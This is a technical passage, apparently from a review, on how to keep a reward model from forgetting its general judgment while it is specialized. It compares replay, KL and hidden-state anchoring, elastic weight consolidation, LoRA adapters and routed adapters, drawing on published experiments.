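These experiments don't show a single best share of replay data. COPR replays 5% of the old data, which makes up about 9% of the combined examples for its last task. In *InstructReplay*, half of each batch is replay, but the replay loss has only a quarter of the weight of the loss on new facts. Raising the replay weight from 0.25 to 4 made Qwen3-4B forget slightly less but reduced its gain by a quarter.

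Too much replay can also weaken specialization in other settings. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Training on reasoning alone lowered its score on LISA, a test of marking objects in images, from 65.1 to 57.6. Drawing equally from reasoning and general datasets kept the score at 65.2, but the model then scored 36.1 on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, compared with 40.7 after training on reasoning alone.

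Their method, RECAP, adjusts the weight of each objective during training. For each objective, it divides the average loss over an earlier window of steps by the average over the latest window, then adds a measure of how much the loss fluctuates. The weight is proportional to the exponential of one-fifth of this sum, so objectives that are still improving or unstable get more weight than those that have settled. RECAP scored 67.2 on LISA and 40.8 on MathVerse, so it seemed to remove the trade-off.

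This result is hard to interpret because the weights became nearly equal. After about 100 steps most objectives had leveled off, and the largest difference in fluctuation was around 0.3. The exponential of 0.3/5 is 1.06, so the most favored objective had only about 6% more weight than the least favored. Early differences were larger, but random variation between training runs could still account for part of the nearly five-point gain on MathVerse.

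RECAP's rule can also lower the weight on general data when more weight is needed to prevent forgetting. If the loss on that data rises from 1.0 to 1.1, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.91, and the weight can fall with it. Phan and colleagues suggest that the method would extend to reward models that grade reasoning steps, but they did not test this. For a specialized reward model, a more direct approach is to check accuracy on a small set of general pairs during training and increase the share of general data when accuracy drops.

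### Which pairs to keep

Random sampling keeps the proportions of the general dataset, which may leave too few pairs in the domains most at risk. If 5% of general pairs concern safety, a random sample of 5,556 contains about 278 of them. Given how much safety accuracy fell in *VERA*, a developer might reserve a larger share for safety and for other subjects that the narrow data doesn't cover.

Pairs that contradict a likely shortcut are especially useful. For the law firm, these are pairs where a plain answer beats a formal one, and for the hospital, pairs where a long answer beats a short one. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training until the model is close to getting them wrong.

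The hospital should drop any general pair whose label its clinicians would reverse, or use the clinicians' label instead. Replaying the original label trains the model against its new purpose.

A more basic objection is that replay protects only what the buffer represents. *Replay on Demand* (2026), which selects replay examples for language models during continued pretraining, says its method requires a buffer that represents what it is meant to protect. The original data for Qwen, one of the models tested, was unavailable, so the researchers replayed another corpus. Forgetting still fell substantially, but loss on held-out text became a less reliable measure of how much the model had forgotten on actual tasks. A reward model that replays a substitute dataset could similarly perform well on pairs from that dataset while getting worse at other judgments.

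Replay can protect skills that the buffer doesn't cover, because all domains share parameters. In *InstructReplay*, even replaying text written without a prompt prevented about two-thirds of the loss on IFEval. However, including data for a skill doesn't guarantee that the model keeps it. Phan and colleagues replayed data for reading text in images, but the score on OCRBench v2, which tests that skill, still fell from 39.5 to 38.1 with equal sampling and to 35.5 with a smaller replay set.

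The general test set therefore needs new prompts from the domains in the buffer, as well as some domains the buffer leaves out. Testing on replayed prompts would make retention look better than it is, because judges can score higher on familiar questions, as Singh and colleagues found. If accuracy holds on the replayed domains but falls on the others, the developer can add pairs from the domains where it fell, but then needs another domain outside the buffer for the next test.

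## Penalizing drift from the starting model

Replay protects general judgment by training on general data again. Developers can instead keep a frozen copy of the starting model and penalize the model in training for moving away from it. This is called anchoring:

total loss = ranking loss on narrow pairs + λ × distance from the frozen copy

The best-known penalty of this kind belongs to a different stage of RLHF. While a policy trains on a reward model's scores, a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point π₀. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the objective as

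average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

This KL divergence compares two probability distributions over responses. A scalar reward model gives each response a single number, so it has no such distribution to compare. A developer who wants "KL anchoring" for a reward model first has to decide what should stay close to the starting model.

### What to hold in place

The closest equivalent for a scalar reward model compares preference probabilities. For a pair of responses, let p be the frozen model's probability that the first is better, which is the sigmoid of the difference in scores, and let q be the same probability from the model in training. Then

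KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither q nor the penalty. The penalty pushes the score difference back toward its old value with a strength equal to the gap between p and q, here 0.3.

This penalty limits how many clear judgments can flip. Reversing a pair that the frozen model ranked with at least 80% confidence produces a divergence of at least 0.19 on that pair. If the average divergence over such pairs is 0.01, at most 0.01/0.19, or about 5%, of them can have flipped. Close pairs have much less protection, since moving the probability from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses the ranking with a divergence of only 0.003.

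A judge model that answers with the single token "A" or "B" can use the same formula. If it writes out its reasons, the penalty compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every position and averages the results. A scalar reward model that keeps its language head during training can also use this penalty, and GRM's DPO loss is related to it. But the language head can keep predicting the same text while the reward head changes, so the penalty protects the network's features but not its scores.

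Developers can also anchor the hidden states. For a text of T tokens, with d numbers in each hidden state, the penalty is

(1 / (T × d)) × Σ ‖h_t − h⁰_t‖²

where h⁰_t is the frozen model's hidden state at token t. This resists some harmless changes, such as adding the same vector to the final states of both responses. It also leaves the reward head free to move. If the law firm's weight on formality, w, sits in the head, the penalty does nothing to stop it from rising.

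The remaining choice is to anchor the weights, either all equally or according to how much each one matters to general judgment.

### The choice of prompts

Penalties on outputs or hidden states need text on which to compare the two models. The narrow training pairs are already available, but on those pairs the penalty works against the training. Suppose the general reward model gave a formal letter a 50% chance of being better than a plain one, and the lawyers always prefer the formal one. With λ = 1, the ranking loss and the KL penalty balance when the model reaches 75%. The penalty has the same effect as replacing the lawyers' label with an average of their opinion and the old model's. It also doesn't directly measure how the model's judgments of poems or code are changing.

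Anchoring on general prompts avoids this conflict. The frozen starting model supplies the target for each pair, so nobody has to label it. When the anchor applies to preference probabilities, it is the same as replay with the starting model's predictions as soft labels.

Researchers often trace the idea to *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016), but that method used the new task's data. Li and Hoiem ran the new images through an old image classifier and recorded its predictions for the old task. They then trained the old output layer to keep reproducing those predictions while a separate layer learned the new task. The two layers make different kinds of predictions about the same image, so they don't contradict each other. A reward model, however, has only one score for both general and specialized judgments. To copy the design, a developer would have to keep the old reward head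 for general prompts and add another for the narrow field.

The table shows how many points of accuracy the classifier lost on its old task. Joint training also used the old images and labels.

| Old task | New task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | Everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Places365 scenes | Bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
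| ImageNet objects | Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

One network could learn both digits and objects with almost no loss when trained on them together. The anchor failed to prevent most of the damage in this case because pictures of digits reveal little about how the network handles pictures of dogs. Legal letters may be a similarly poor guide to how a reward model scores poems.

*InstructReplay* found the same pattern in language models. A KL penalty on the new-fact answers prevented only about a quarter of the forgetting, while the same penalty on the models' own answers to general instructions prevented most of it. As with replay, the hospital should leave out general prompts on which its clinicians disagree with the old model.

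### Penalties on the weights

Weight penalties need no text during specialization. The simplest is L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

(α/2) × Σ (θ_k − θ⁰_k)²

Here θ_k is one of the model's weights and θ⁰_k its starting value. Ordinary weight decay has the same form but pulls every weight toward zero. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) compared the two on image classifiers.

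They also tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced. EWC holds each weight with a spring whose stiffness depends on the weight's importance to the old task:

(λ/2) × Σ F_k (θ_k − θ⁰_k)²

The importance F_k is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to that weight. For a scalar reward model, it works out as

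F_k = average over general pairs of p(1 − p) × (∂Δ/∂θ_k)²

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. Computing it takes general pairs but no labels, and only once, before specialization. The developer of a general reward model could publish these numbers along with the weights, even if privacy rules prevented the release of the preference data.

EWC approximates the KL penalty on preference probabilities, measured on general data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation for policies. The KL divergence and its slope are both zero at the starting model, so for small weight changes the divergence depends on its curvature, which is given by the Fisher information matrix. EWC keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, so it ignores interactions between weights. The approximation also becomes less accurate as the model moves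 further from its starting point.

The law firm's reward model shows why importance can matter. L2-SP penalizes the model's general weight on formality, w, and its letters-only weight, v, equally, so they rise together. Reaching 90% confidence on the firm's letters requires the two weights to total 2.2, which puts w at 1.1, well above the 0.5 at which general accuracy collapses. A penalty strong enough to keep w below 0.5 limits confidence on the letters to 73%. EWC gives v an importance of zero because v has no effect on general pairs. It gives w an importance of 0.79 if the two responses in each general pair differ by 1 in correctness and by 2 in formality. The penalty therefore pushes w back toward 0 and leaves v free to rise.

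The gradients from general pairs cancel at w = 0 in this example, but their squares don't, so EWC detects a risk that doesn't show in the average gradient. The gradients must be squared before they are averaged, because squaring the average gradient of a large batch would hide the risk again.

In real networks, the parameters that matter for the old task are rarely so separate from those that matter for the new one. In experiments by Li and colleagues, weighting the penalty by each parameter's importance helped only slightly. The table shows the accuracy lost on the old task, in percentage points.

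| New task | Weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP with Fisher weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Both penalties also improved accuracy on the new task, classifying indoor scenes, from 79.6% with weight decay to 84.2% with L2-SP and 84.0% with Fisher weights. The classifiers had few images to learn from, so staying near a good starting point reduced overfitting. A reward model trained on a few thousand expert pairs is in a similar position. The comparison with weight decay may overstate how much the penalties help retention, since weight decay pulls weights toward zero, which could itself have caused some of the forgetting.

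Li and Hoiem found that a penalty on outputs gave a better trade-off than L2-SP, and suggested that many small changes in the weights can add up to a large change in the output. But Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, had success with EWC on models that classify pairs of sentences, for example by whether evidence supports a claim. For the same gain on new data, their models forgot less of the original data than models with ordinary fine-tuning did. These classifiers are similar to scalar reward models, which also take two texts together as input and output a judgment.

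The right strength for EWC, λ, depends on the scale of the Fisher values, so a developer can't expect a value of λ from another model to work. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) estimates the Fisher values from 100 batches of general text, leaves them unnormalized and tries λ from 1,000 to 40,000.

### Hidden-state anchoring in reward models

The main evidence on reward models themselves comes from Le and colleagues, who call their hidden-state penalty ANCHOR. They tested whether a strong model can learn preferences from a weaker one and apply them to unfamiliar data. They trained a small teacher reward model on half of a preference dataset and had it label the other half. An 8-billion-parameter student then learned from those labels. The Llama teachers had 1 billion parameters, and the Qwen teachers had 1.7 billion.

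The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each student on one dataset and tested it on all three in its category. ANCHOR adds the hidden-state penalty at the last layer, averaged over the tokens of each response, with λ = 0.0001. The frozen reference is the language model before any reward training, and the text comes from the student's own training pairs.

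ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other ways of learning from the teacher. Those comparisons overlap because they come from only 36 accuracies per method. For example, one measure is the student's advantage over the teacher on an unfamiliar dataset, and another is that advantage minus any shortfall on the training dataset. The two are identical whenever the student at least matches the teacher on the training dataset.

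ANCHOR did better than students trained without the penalty in 18 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, tied in one and did worse in five. The average improvement was about one percentage point, both on unfamiliar datasets and on the training dataset. The students trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences about helpfulness, show how much the effect varied. All figures are accuracies in percent.

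| Student | Test data | Weak teacher | No penalty | ANCHOR | Student with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 59.4 | 59.4 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 67.4 | 67.6 | 72.1 | 71.9 |

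In Qwen's transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the anchored student did worse than its teacher, and changing the penalty's strength or layer didn't fix this. The student trained on human labels also did worse than the teacher, so bad labels can't be the whole explanation. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 but only 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and penalizing drift in the hidden states can't remove such a mismatch between the datasets' preferences.

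Le and colleagues tried λ at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in three settings. The weakest penalty gave the best or tied-best accuracy on all nine tests, so an even weaker one might have worked better. Anchoring the last layer beat anchoring two middle layers on eight of the nine, though often only slightly. In a representative run, the penalty added about 14% to the training time, because every response also has to pass through the frozen model. The finished reward model takes no extra compute to use.

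The researchers also froze some of the trained networks and fitted a new linear head to each, using human labels from HelpSteer3. The new head scored 75.2% on HelpSteer3 and 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful with the anchored network, compared with 71.1% and 55.1% with the network trained without the penalty. The method resembles the refit test for hidden abilities, and the result suggests that the penalty preserved useful information in the hidden states, or at least helped the network learn it. The smallest drift isn't necessarily best, though, since the most strongly anchored networks stayed closest to their starting states and judged worse.

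These experiments measure transfer relative to a weak teacher, and the students had no general reward model training to forget. When specializing a reward model, the frozen reference would be the general reward model. ANCHOR also did better than a few simpler ways of limiting change, including L2-SP, in most comparisons.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task

For a developer without general prompts, drift on the narrow task may be a good enough warning of forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that it often is for language models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers or reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting on general benchmarks.

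Across both methods, the best predictor of forgetting was the average KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task's prompts, where π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier, where the researchers could measure everything more precisely. In the classifier, the change in weights explained only 58% when weighted by Fisher information, and the change in hidden activations explained at most 55%.

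The classifier had to label pictures of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even number, so it could solve the task in many ways. Supervised fine-tuning on arbitrary correct answers moved it far from its starting outputs, while reinforcement learning favored correct answers to which the classifier already gave high probability. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct answers that required the least change, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They conclude that closeness to the starting model matters more than the training algorithm.

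They used no explicit KL penalty in the reinforcement learning runs, so they measured the divergence but did not control it. Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but removing its KL penalty made little difference in most of their experiments. They attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own recent outputs. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. If old and new behavior hardly overlap, reinforcement learning toward a target that includes both creates very little pressure to change old behavior that is already correct.

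The prediction doesn't always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares divergence and forgetting after two language models learned new facts. On one dataset, more divergence came with more forgetting, but on the other, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation is based on only six training runs, so this is weak evidence against the prediction.

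Luo and colleagues make a more basic objection, which is that forgetting depends on how the model's behavior changes on old tasks. They prove that

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B × √((H/2) × KL on the old task)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and the KL divergence is an average per token. The guarantee is loose for long responses. With rewards from 0 to 1 and 1,000 tokens, ruling out a loss of more than 10 points requires an average divergence below 0.00002. For a single preference verdict, H is 1 and the bound is much tighter. A divergence of 0.19 allows the probability to change by at most 0.31, and in the example of 0.8 and 0.5 it changed by 0.30.

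Luo and colleagues also trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence. Without a KL penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 59.3% accuracy when tested on each task right after training on it, but only 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With a penalty on the current task's prompts, the averages were 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty therefore reduced forgetting in this case, although the researchers report no consistent gain in final accuracy across model sizes.

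One method marks the weights that moved most during each task and penalizes later changes to them. Adding it to another reinforcement learning algorithm raised final accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3% with almost no loss in learning. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. The 67.3% came from penalizing the absolute size of each change. Penalizing the squared size gave 57.4%, perhaps because a squared penalty barely discourages small changes spread across many weights.

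If a general reward model and its base model are both public, a developer could subtract one set of weights from the other to find which weights the general training changed most, then try protecting those weights during specialization. The method would require no general data, but the evidence for it so far comes only from policies.

Drift on narrow pairs probably cannot predict forgetting in a scalar reward model. The law firm's model can reach 90% confidence on every pair of letters with w at 2.2 and v at 0, or with w at 0 and v at 2.2. Both solutions have the same KL divergence from the starting model on the firm's pairs, 0.51, but one has 50% general accuracy and the other has 100%. A policy can usually choose among many good responses, some closer to its old behavior than others. A scalar reward model has only one correct ranking for each labeled pair, so drift on those pairs mostly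 measures how much it has learned.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds a related problem in a simple classifier. Training on correct labels can still cause forgetting if the classifier also learns stylistic preferences specific to the new task, because this shifts the boundary between the classes. Learning the firm's preference for formality could cause similar forgetting in a reward model. A developer can therefore get an early warning by measuring the divergence on unlabeled general pairs.

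Judge models that write out their reasons are more like the policies in *RL's Razor*, since many explanations can lead to the same correct verdict. Training them by reinforcement learning may therefore cause less forgetting than training them to imitate fixed critiques. But the judge in *RM-OPD* learned mathematics by reinforcement learning and still became worse at judging safety.

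## Low-rank adapters and frozen weights

Anchoring lets every weight move but penalizes the movement. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, and a matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the rank r is 16. A has 16 rows and reduces the input to 16 numbers, and B turns those 16 numbers into a correction to the output. The constant α sets the correction's scale. Training W would change 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. A and B together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training begins.

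Developers mostly use LoRA to save memory. It cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, according to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026). LoRA also has a reputation for preventing forgetting, based on two claims. One is that a developer can switch the adapter off and get the general model back. The other is that a model with its adapter on forgets less than a fully fine-tuned one.

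### Switching the adapter off

The first claim is true by construction. W stayed frozen, so without BA the network computes exactly what it did before. If specialization also trained the reward head, the developer also needs a saved copy of the old head to restore the original model.

A developer who fully fine-tunes a model can also keep a copy of the original, so the adapter's advantage is that it takes much less storage. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a count of about 3 million parameters for a rank-1 adapter covering all the weight matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At rank 256, the adapter has 700 million parameters, so a low-rank adapter isn't always small.

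Switching the adapter off also removes everything it learned. A law firm can then have the general judge or the legal judge, but not both in one model. If a developer trains the same adapter on general preferences first and narrow ones afterwards, switching it off removes what it learned from both. To recover the general judge, the developer needs a copy of the adapter from before the narrow training.

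### How a small adapter can still do damage

The rank limits how many directions a correction can use but not how large the correction is. Suppose the law firm's reward model has a final layer that computes Wx, and the reward head u turns the result into a score. A rank-1 adapter consists of two vectors, a and b, and changes the score to

u · Wx + (u · b)(a · x)

If a · x measures how formal a text is, then u · b is w, the weight on formality. A rank-1 adapter can learn the same shortcut as full fine-tuning, because training can raise w past 0.5 by making b longer.

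In general, a low rank is also unlikely to prevent the model from absorbing narrow preferences. Each preference label carries at most one bit of information, so 50,000 pairs carry at most 50,000 bits. The rank-1 Llama adapter has 60 times that many parameters, and Thinking Machines cites research in which neural networks stored about two bits per parameter. This estimate covers only storage capacity and doesn't predict which solution training will find, but it gives little reason to expect that limited capacity will stop the model from forgetting.

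The sequential DPO experiments by Bhandari and colleagues support this, since all of their losses, up to 10.7 points, occurred with LoRA. Because they trained only adapters, the experiments can't show whether full fine-tuning would have caused larger losses.

### Learning less and forgetting less

The best-known comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), by Biderman, Portes and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics with both methods, using LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and tuned the learning rate for each method. They measured learning with programming problems (HumanEval) or school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and general ability with the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science.

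The table shows the results of training on about 110,000 programming questions with answers. All figures are percentages, and a pass is one run through the training data.

| Training | Code, 4 passes | General, 1 pass | General, 4 passes | General, 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.8 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 60.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 41.7 | 65.2 | 63.2 | 51.0 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 51.7 |
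| Full fine-tuning | 47.0 | 59.5 | 51.2 | 41.4 |

LoRA kept more general ability than full fine-tuning when both had learned about the same amount of code. Full fine-tuning reached its best code score, 49.7%, after eight passes, when its general score was 44.6%. LoRA at rank 256 reached 49.8% after four passes, with a general score of 63.1%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the true code scores could differ by a few points, but that is small compared with the 18-point gap in general ability. Rank 16 kept the most general ability but learned much less code.

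The advantage disappeared in mathematics. After two passes, full fine-tuning scored 64.1% on GSM8K and 59.9% on the general tests. LoRA at rank 256 took four passes to reach 62.5% on GSM8K, and its general score was the same. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems in English are closer than code to what the model had already learned, so there was less to change. By that reasoning, LoRA would help a reward model most when the narrow field is unlike its earlier training.

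Training length also mattered. On Tülu-v2-mix, a mix of conversations, mathematics and code, the fully fine-tuned model had the best general score after two passes, at 66.0% compared with 64.9 to 65.3% for LoRA. After six passes it had the worst, at 62.1% compared with 62.9 to 65.7%. Reward models usually train for one or two passes, so LoRA has less forgetting to prevent, although the code experiment shows a six-point gap after the first pass.

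LoRA also did better than two common ways of limiting overfitting, weight decay and attention dropout (which randomly disables part of the network during training). With either method, the model learned and forgot about as much as with plain full fine-tuning.

### When LoRA learns as much

Low ranks learned less in these experiments, which is a drawback for specialization. Thinking Machines found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning when the adapters have enough capacity for the dataset and cover all the layers, especially the large feed-forward layers that hold most of the parameters. The original LoRA method adapted only some of the attention matrices, and attention-only adapters learned worse even with a similar number of parameters.

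When both conditions held, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning data. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same rate can make LoRA look worse than it is.

The company measured training loss and reward but not forgetting, so its results remove one objection to adapters without showing that adapters protect general judgment. According to the 2026 review, LoRA can outperform full fine-tuning when the latter overfits. LoRA may therefore even learn better on small datasets, which is encouraging for a reward model trained on a few thousand expert pairs.

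### When LoRA forgets more

The advice to use a high learning rate may conflict with retention. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify texts, which is close to what a scalar reward model does. They measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on text like its original training data.

LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even at the same accuracy on the new task, but it caused more at high learning rates. Fixing the scale α at 8 also caused more forgetting than setting it to twice the rank, although both settings reached the same accuracy on the new task. A developer who chooses settings only by that accuracy could therefore pick ones that cause more forgetting without noticing.

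Shuttleworth and colleagues traced the damage by breaking each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces, ordered by strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing pieces, while LoRA added strong new ones, which they call intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the originals. Across the RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97.

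They then tested whether the intruders cause forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, shrinking it to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking original pieces of similar strength made forgetting worse. A developer could try this on a specialized reward model without retraining it, and use general test pairs to choose how far to shrink the intruders.

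LoRA did worst when training continued through several tasks. The team trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each finished adapter into the weights before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks, which is the reverse of what Biderman and colleagues found in their code experiment. Each adapter added its own intruder dimensions, which accumulated. The researchers refitted the classification head before every test, so a mismatched head can't explain the drop in performance.

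Many developers could run into this problem. If they build a general reward model with LoRA, merge the adapter into the weights, and then specialize the result with another adapter, they have already done two rounds of adapter training. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping the adapters separate, which avoids the accumulation.

The result also depends on the setting in other comparisons. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports that LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning in one experiment (6.6 points versus 5.3) but less in another (0.4 versus 2.7). In the first experiment, starting the adapters from weaker directions of the original weight matrices reduced forgetting to about 2 points, and the model learned the new task just as well. Forgetting seems to depend more on which directions the adapter changes than on how few parameters it has.

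Developers can also combine adapters with anchoring. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA substantially lowered accuracy on the model's original domain. Penalizing changes to the adapter weights most important to that domain, a method similar to elastic weight consolidation, recovered about 4 points. Estimating the weights' importance from broader data reduced forgetting further.

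### Freezing the whole network

The most cautious option is to freeze the entire language model and train only a reward head. With 400,000 training pairs, this was the weakest of the methods that Yang and colleagues compared with GRM. It scored seven or eight points below an ordinary reward model on Unified-Feedback and HHH-Alignment. The ordinary model was trained with rank-32 LoRA rather than full fine-tuning, so low-rank changes to the network were enough to produce the gain.

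Increasing the training data from 8,000 to 400,000 pairs raised the frozen network's accuracy on Unified-Feedback only from 62.2% to 63.8%, while the LoRA model's rose from 66.1% to 72.1%. The frozen network was less accurate with both amounts of data, even though its head had one more layer than the LoRA model's.

A general reward model might be a better network to freeze, because its features already support judgments of quality. It would also take little compute to run, since one pass through the network could provide features for a general head and several specialized ones. But freezing the network, like anchoring its hidden states, doesn't protect general judgment if a single retrained head scores every prompt.

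### Adapted robot rewards

The most direct test of LoRA on an existing reward model comes from robotics. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a robot's reward function on a few preferences about style and called the result "catastrophic reward forgetting." In one simulation, a robot arm had learned to close a drawer. After fine-tuning on 200 comparisons that favored closing it from the right, the reward function gave high scores only to a narrow range of situations. The arm learned to avoid the left side but could push the table instead of the drawer.

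FLoRA freezes the reward network and trains rank-16 adapters. It was tested on six simulated tasks, each with two amounts of preference data, and a policy was trained on each adapted reward function. In all 12 cases, the policy did better on the original task with FLoRA than with full fine-tuning. It also did better on the new style in eight of them, so FLoRA didn't generally preserve performance on the original task by failing to learn the new style.

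There were exceptions. With 200 preferences on the drawer task, FLoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on the original objective (3,576 versus 2,971) but lower on style (−94 versus −18, where higher is better). Results also varied widely among the five random seeds.

Marta and colleagues compared FLoRA with training on the original and new preferences together, a form of replay. FLoRA did better on the original task in 11 of 12 cases but worse on style in seven. These results are surprisingly strong for a method that uses none of the original data, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

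They also measured the reward functions themselves on the drawer task, using the EPIC distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is the correlation between two reward functions after removing differences that can't affect which policy is best. The distance from the original reward was 0.216 for FLoRA, 0.311 for training on old and new preferences together, and 0.327 for full fine-tuning. These distances correspond to ρ values of about 0.91, 0.81 and 0.79.

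In a test on a real four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person, the new preference was for the robot to stay on one side. It completed the task in 13 of 20 trials with FLoRA and in 2 of 20 after full fine-tuning. With SURF, a third method that adds augmented and automatically labeled data, it succeeded in 15 but nearly collided in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for FLoRA.

Unlike most of the evidence on LoRA, these experiments start from a trained reward function and test how specialization changes it. But the networks had only three hidden layers of 256 units. A rank-16 adapter for a 256-by-256 matrix has 12.5% as many parameters as the matrix itself, compared with 0.8% for the language model matrix above. The preferences were also simulated using formulas, with about 10% errors added. Nobody knows whether the advantage would be as large in a reward model for text.

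### Different settings for different domains

The best way to restrict training may depend on the domain. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained reward models of 150 and 400 million parameters to judge chat, reasoning or safety. For each domain, Pan searched over how many lower layers to freeze and whether to use DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. DoRA worked much better than full fine-tuning for reasoning, but the best chat and safety models didn't use it.

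The three larger specialists averaged 86.4% on RewardBench, while a single model of the same size trained on all three domains scored 75.6%. Even the 150-million-parameter specialists, at 78.4%, beat the larger combined model. This suggests that one small model can't easily learn all three kinds of judgment, but Pan didn't test the training methods separately. The models also started from a language model with no preference training, so they had no general judgment to lose.

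The 86.4% also depends on using the right specialist for every question. RewardBench labels its domains, so the choice is easy there, but users' prompts don't have labels.

### Choosing an adapter for each prompt

A developer with several adapters can train a router, a classifier that selects an adapter for each prompt. In *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained one adapter for each of five preference datasets and another as the router, all on the same small language model.

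Two of the datasets are of little use for comparing the methods, because every model scored close to chance (50%) on HellaSwag and above 99% on a set of machine-written responses. The table shows percent accuracy on the other three.

| Reward model | Parameters (millions) | Anthropic | SHP | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, fully trained | 185 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 73.1 |
| One model, one adapter | 187 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 72.3 |
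| Five adapters and a router | 197 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Five full models and a router | 1,110 | 63.3 | 64.2 | 73.0 |

Routed adapters came close to the accuracy of separate models while taking less than a fifth of the space. They scored about three points higher than a single adapter on SHP but almost one point lower on OASST. Adding a domain requires only training a new adapter and retraining the router, so the existing adapters don't change. But the router was tested on the same five kinds of prompt it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar kind.

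A reward model specialized for one domain can be useless in another. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge how close an AI agent was to its goal in five text-based environments, with one model for each environment and one trained on all five. The model trained on online shopping had an EPIC distance from the true reward of 0.242 on shopping tasks but 0.707 on household tasks, which by the formula above means zero correlation with the true reward.

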